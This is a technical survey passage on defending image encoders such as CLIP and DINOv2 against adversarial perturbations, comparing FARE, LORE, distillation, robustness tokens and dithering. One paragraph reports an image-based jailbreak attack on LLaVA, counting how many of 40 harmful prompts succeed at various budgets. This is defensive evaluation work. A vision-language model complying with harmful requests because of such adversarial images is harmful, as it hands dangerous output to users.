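An image encoder that resists small perturbations may still handle natural variation poorly. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

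### A limit on drift

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy fell sharply early in FARE training, especially at budgets of 8/255 and above. FARE limits the drift of clean features only indirectly, through the worst-case loss. LORE minimises the same loss but adds an explicit limit for every image:

$$\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\big\|\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

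If the original features have length 10 and ρ is 0.1, the clean features may move by at most 3.2. Training enforces this with a penalty

$$\lambda(x)\Big(\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2-\rho\,\big\|\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big)$$

A small second network sets the penalty weight λ(x) for each image. After every few encoder updates, that network raises the weight on images that exceed the limit and lowers it on the others. Using one fixed weight for all images gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

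Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that the limit keeps every cosine similarity within 2√ρ of its original value. For ρ = 0.1, this allows changes of up to 0.63, which is too loose to guarantee that CLIP's answers stay the same. The measured results are more convincing; they are averaged over the same 13 datasets as before, but with a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32.

| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
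|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 44.7% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| LORE⁴ | 50.2% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

LORE gains four to six points at every budget, including on clean images. With a training budget of 1/255, its advantage on clean images shrinks to half a point, as expected if the limit mainly corrects the damage done by strong attacks. It also performs better than FARE on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions. The main experiments test classification, so they don't show whether LLaVA would gain as much.

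### Distilling robust CLIP into a smaller encoder

FARE and LORE produce an encoder of the same size as the original. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, train a smaller one with two teachers, as MTARD does: an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP for attacked images and the original CLIP for clean ones. The weight on the robust teacher depends on the confidence of both teachers, meaning the highest probability each assigns to any class:

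$$w_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(r-\tau)}},\qquad r=\frac{\text{confidence of robust teacher}}{\text{confidence of clean teacher}}$$

The clean teacher gets the remaining weight. With λ = 5 and τ = 0.5, for example, the robust teacher's weight is 0.92 when the confidences are 0.9 and 0.9, and 0.30 when they are 0.3 and 0.9.

Lee and Chung's SAAD does almost the reverse, giving more weight to images on which the robust teacher is uncertain. SAAD changes how much an image counts, while MMT-ARD changes which teacher the student follows, so the two methods don't directly conflict. But Lee and Chung's results give reason to doubt that a confident robust teacher is the more useful one.

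The evidence for MMT-ARD is weak. Li and colleagues claim a 4.32-point gain in robust accuracy for a ViT-B/32 student on ImageNet, starting from 45.02%. In their results table, however, the student reaches 49.00% with only the robust teacher and 49.34% with both, a gain of 0.34 points at 1/255. At 4/255, the second teacher lowered robust accuracy from 13.76% to 12.92%. Clean accuracy rose from 61.84% to 63.48%. A ResNet-101 student gained more, from 20.44% to 27.30% at 1/255. All tests used PGD, not AutoAttack.

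The ablations are more informative about how much a clean teacher can contribute. They measure robust accuracy at 2/255.

| Supervision of the ViT-B/32 student | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 61.96% | 34.56% |
| Both teachers, equal weights | 72.14% | 11.54% |
| Both teachers, fixed weights of 6 to 1 | 63.88% | 34.42% |
| Both teachers, weights set by confidence | 63.48% | 34.78% |

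Giving the clean teacher an equal share removed two thirds of the robustness. A small share removed almost none, but raised clean accuracy by only two points. The confidence rule did no better than a well-chosen fixed ratio.

### Defences that leave the weights alone

The trainable tokens that *Robustness Tokens* adds to DINOv2's input are a much cheaper defence. Training leaves the encoder's weights as they are and adjusts ten tokens, written $r$, to maximise

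$$\cos\big(f(r,x),f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f(r,x'),f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the frozen encoder, $x$ the clean image and $x'$ the attacked one. This is feature alignment with the original encoder as the target, as in FARE. Training takes about 200 small steps, and 30 steps of PGD produce each attacked image.

For the large DINOv2, the tokens lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 85.5% to 84.2% but raised accuracy from 0.3% to 62.9% under PGD and from 1.8% to 60.1% under AutoAttack. They also raised segmentation mIoU under attack from 4.5 to 21.2.

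However, these attacks targeted the encoder without its tokens. The paper calls them white-box attacks because the attacker knows all the original weights, but the tokens stay secret. The AutoAttack figure therefore measures how well adversarial images made for the original encoder transfer to the slightly different defended model, not how well that model resists attacks designed against it. Training the tokens takes so little time that an attacker could train similar ones and use them to prepare a better attack, as the paper acknowledges.

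Belousov and colleagues' results show how much such a test can overstate a defence's robustness. Their attack, with a budget of 3/255, cut a small DINOv2's classification accuracy on PASCAL VOC from 94.89% to zero. Blurring the attacked images before classifying them restored it to 88.60%. Blurring is easy to include in an attack's gradient calculation, so an attacker who knew about it could probably overcome most of that protection.

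Belousov and colleagues propose dithering as a defence. It rounds each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Under a stronger attack designed to survive such processing, three-level dithering followed by a blur gave 79.55% accuracy, compared with 69.72% for blur alone and 0.39% for no defence. The dithering and blur lowered clean accuracy to 90.83%. They also report that dithering remained effective against an attacker who approximates its gradient. These results are among the best recent ones for a frozen encoder, but the method alters the image instead of aligning the features.

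### Larger budgets and other norms

Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 ViT-B/14 and attacked its ImageNet classifications with AutoPGD. The encoder, aligned at a perturbation budget of 4/255, kept little accuracy at 8/255.

| Encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE⁴ | 78.3% | 44.0% | 6.5% |
| LORE⁴ | 80.2% | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| FARE⁸ | 69.4% | 44.1% | 16.0% |
| LORE⁸ | 80.5% | 48.5% | 21.8% |

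Training at 8/255 roughly doubles accuracy against attacks of that size. It lowers FARE's clean accuracy by nine points but does not lower LORE's. LORE's advantage is less consistent on the smaller ViT-S/14, where LORE⁴ scores 30.3% at 4/255 and FARE⁴ scores 30.7%.

Results for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests) seem to contradict this sharp decline. Schlarmann and colleagues ran an image-based jailbreak attack on LLaVA with much larger budgets and counted how many of 40 harmful prompts succeeded.

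| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With a robust encoder, the attack added at most three successful jailbreaks at budgets up to eight times the training budget. This is probably because a jailbreak requires finer control over the language model's output than a wrong classification does, or because this attack is too weak. Stable features at 32/255 are a much less likely explanation, since classification already fails at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

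The main tests of FARE and LORE all use the ℓ∞ norm, and good results under it don't establish robustness under another norm. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every one by up to that amount, for an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1. An ℓ2 budget of 3 allows only a shorter perturbation, but the attacker can change nine values from minimum to maximum, and alignment at 4/255 doesn't train the encoder on changes that large.

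Pulfer and colleagues' attacks come closest to an ℓ2 test because they fix the root-mean-square change, which corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 3.9 for an image of this size. They also cap the change to each value at 8/255. The results show that ordinary features fail under these limits, but they don't show how robust aligned features would be, because the attacks targeted only undefended encoders.

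### What fine-tuning does to robustness

A frozen encoder keeps its alignment, but many users fine-tune every layer for their own task. Ordinary full fine-tuning will probably remove most of the robustness, because it trains the encoder for accuracy on clean images. The encoder can return to using non-robust patterns, and nothing in the loss keeps an attacked image's features near those of the clean image.

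Li and colleagues' detector lost most of the benefit of its robust backbone when it was trained with AdamW at the full learning rate, even on attacked images. Fine-tuning without attacks should do at least as much harm. The main experiments with FARE and LORE keep the encoder frozen after alignment, so they do not measure how much robustness fine-tuning removes. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims for a defence that lasts when users adapt the encoder, whether they train only the last layer or every layer.

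Schlarmann and colleagues suggest reversing the order when a vision-language model needs its own fine-tuned encoder. Developers would finish the ordinary training first, then apply FARE with the fine-tuned encoder as the target. This avoids the problem with little extra work, but each fine-tuned encoder needs its own alignment.

In some results, fine-tuning appears to act as a defence. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned undefended encoders on ImageNet, then tested them with adversarial images made for the original public versions. The table shows accuracy under the attack that targets only features.

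| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA keeps the original weights and trains only small additions to them, so the encoder stays similar enough for the old attacks to work. Full fine-tuning changes the features so much that the old attacks mostly fail. But an attacker with access to the fine-tuned model could compute new ones, which this test does not cover.

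### From linear probes to segmentation and detection

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with one trained on labels, using the same encoders across several tasks. All eight were public models without adversarial training, so the study shows whether differences in robustness carry over between tasks but does not test whether the effects of alignment do. The table gives clean scores for four of them, followed by average scores over several attacks. The encoder stayed frozen in every case.

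| Encoder | ImageNet | Linear probes on other datasets | Segmentation | Person detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 / 40.5 | 80.5 / 40.3 | 76.2 / 19.9 | 87.3 / 18.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 / 37.0 | 79.9 / 37.7 | 77.9 / 20.5 | 88.4 / 14.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 / 32.6 | 79.2 / 32.4 | 76.5 / 19.2 | 86.6 / 20.5 |
| Supervised | 76.1 / 34.5 | 74.6 / 31.2 | 74.2 / 16.5 | 86.1 / 18.0 |

The scores under attack are high for undefended models, which usually score almost zero under stronger attacks. The averages include weak one-step attacks and universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image. They can be used to rank the encoders, but they are weak evidence of how robust any of them would be in practice.

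With linear probes, the ranking carried over well. The share of accuracy that an encoder lost on ImageNet correlated at 0.94 with the share it lost on the other datasets. With full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.36 for attacks tailored to each image but stayed at 0.93 for universal perturbations.

Tailored attacks also removed less of the encoders' accuracy after fine-tuning, an average of 49% compared with 60% with linear probes. This is consistent with the expectation that fine-tuning makes an aligned encoder less robust, because these encoders had little robustness to begin with. Weak attacks may also explain part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, SwAV's accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 19.4% with a linear probe to 79.9% after fine-tuning.

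In segmentation, every encoder lost about three quarters of its score under attack, whatever its ranking on ImageNet. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers instead of the encoder. Alternatively, the encoders may all have failed, so that their differences on ImageNet did not carry over to segmentation. Pulfer and colleagues' results support this second explanation, at least for DINOv2, since attacking the patch tokens alone did nearly as much damage as attacking the segmentation output.

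The detection results depend on the dataset. VICReg was among the most robust encoders on ImageNet but lost 84% of its score in person detection, more than the supervised encoder did. On COCO, the supervised encoder was the least robust, losing 67%, while Barlow Twins, another self-supervised encoder, lost 50%.
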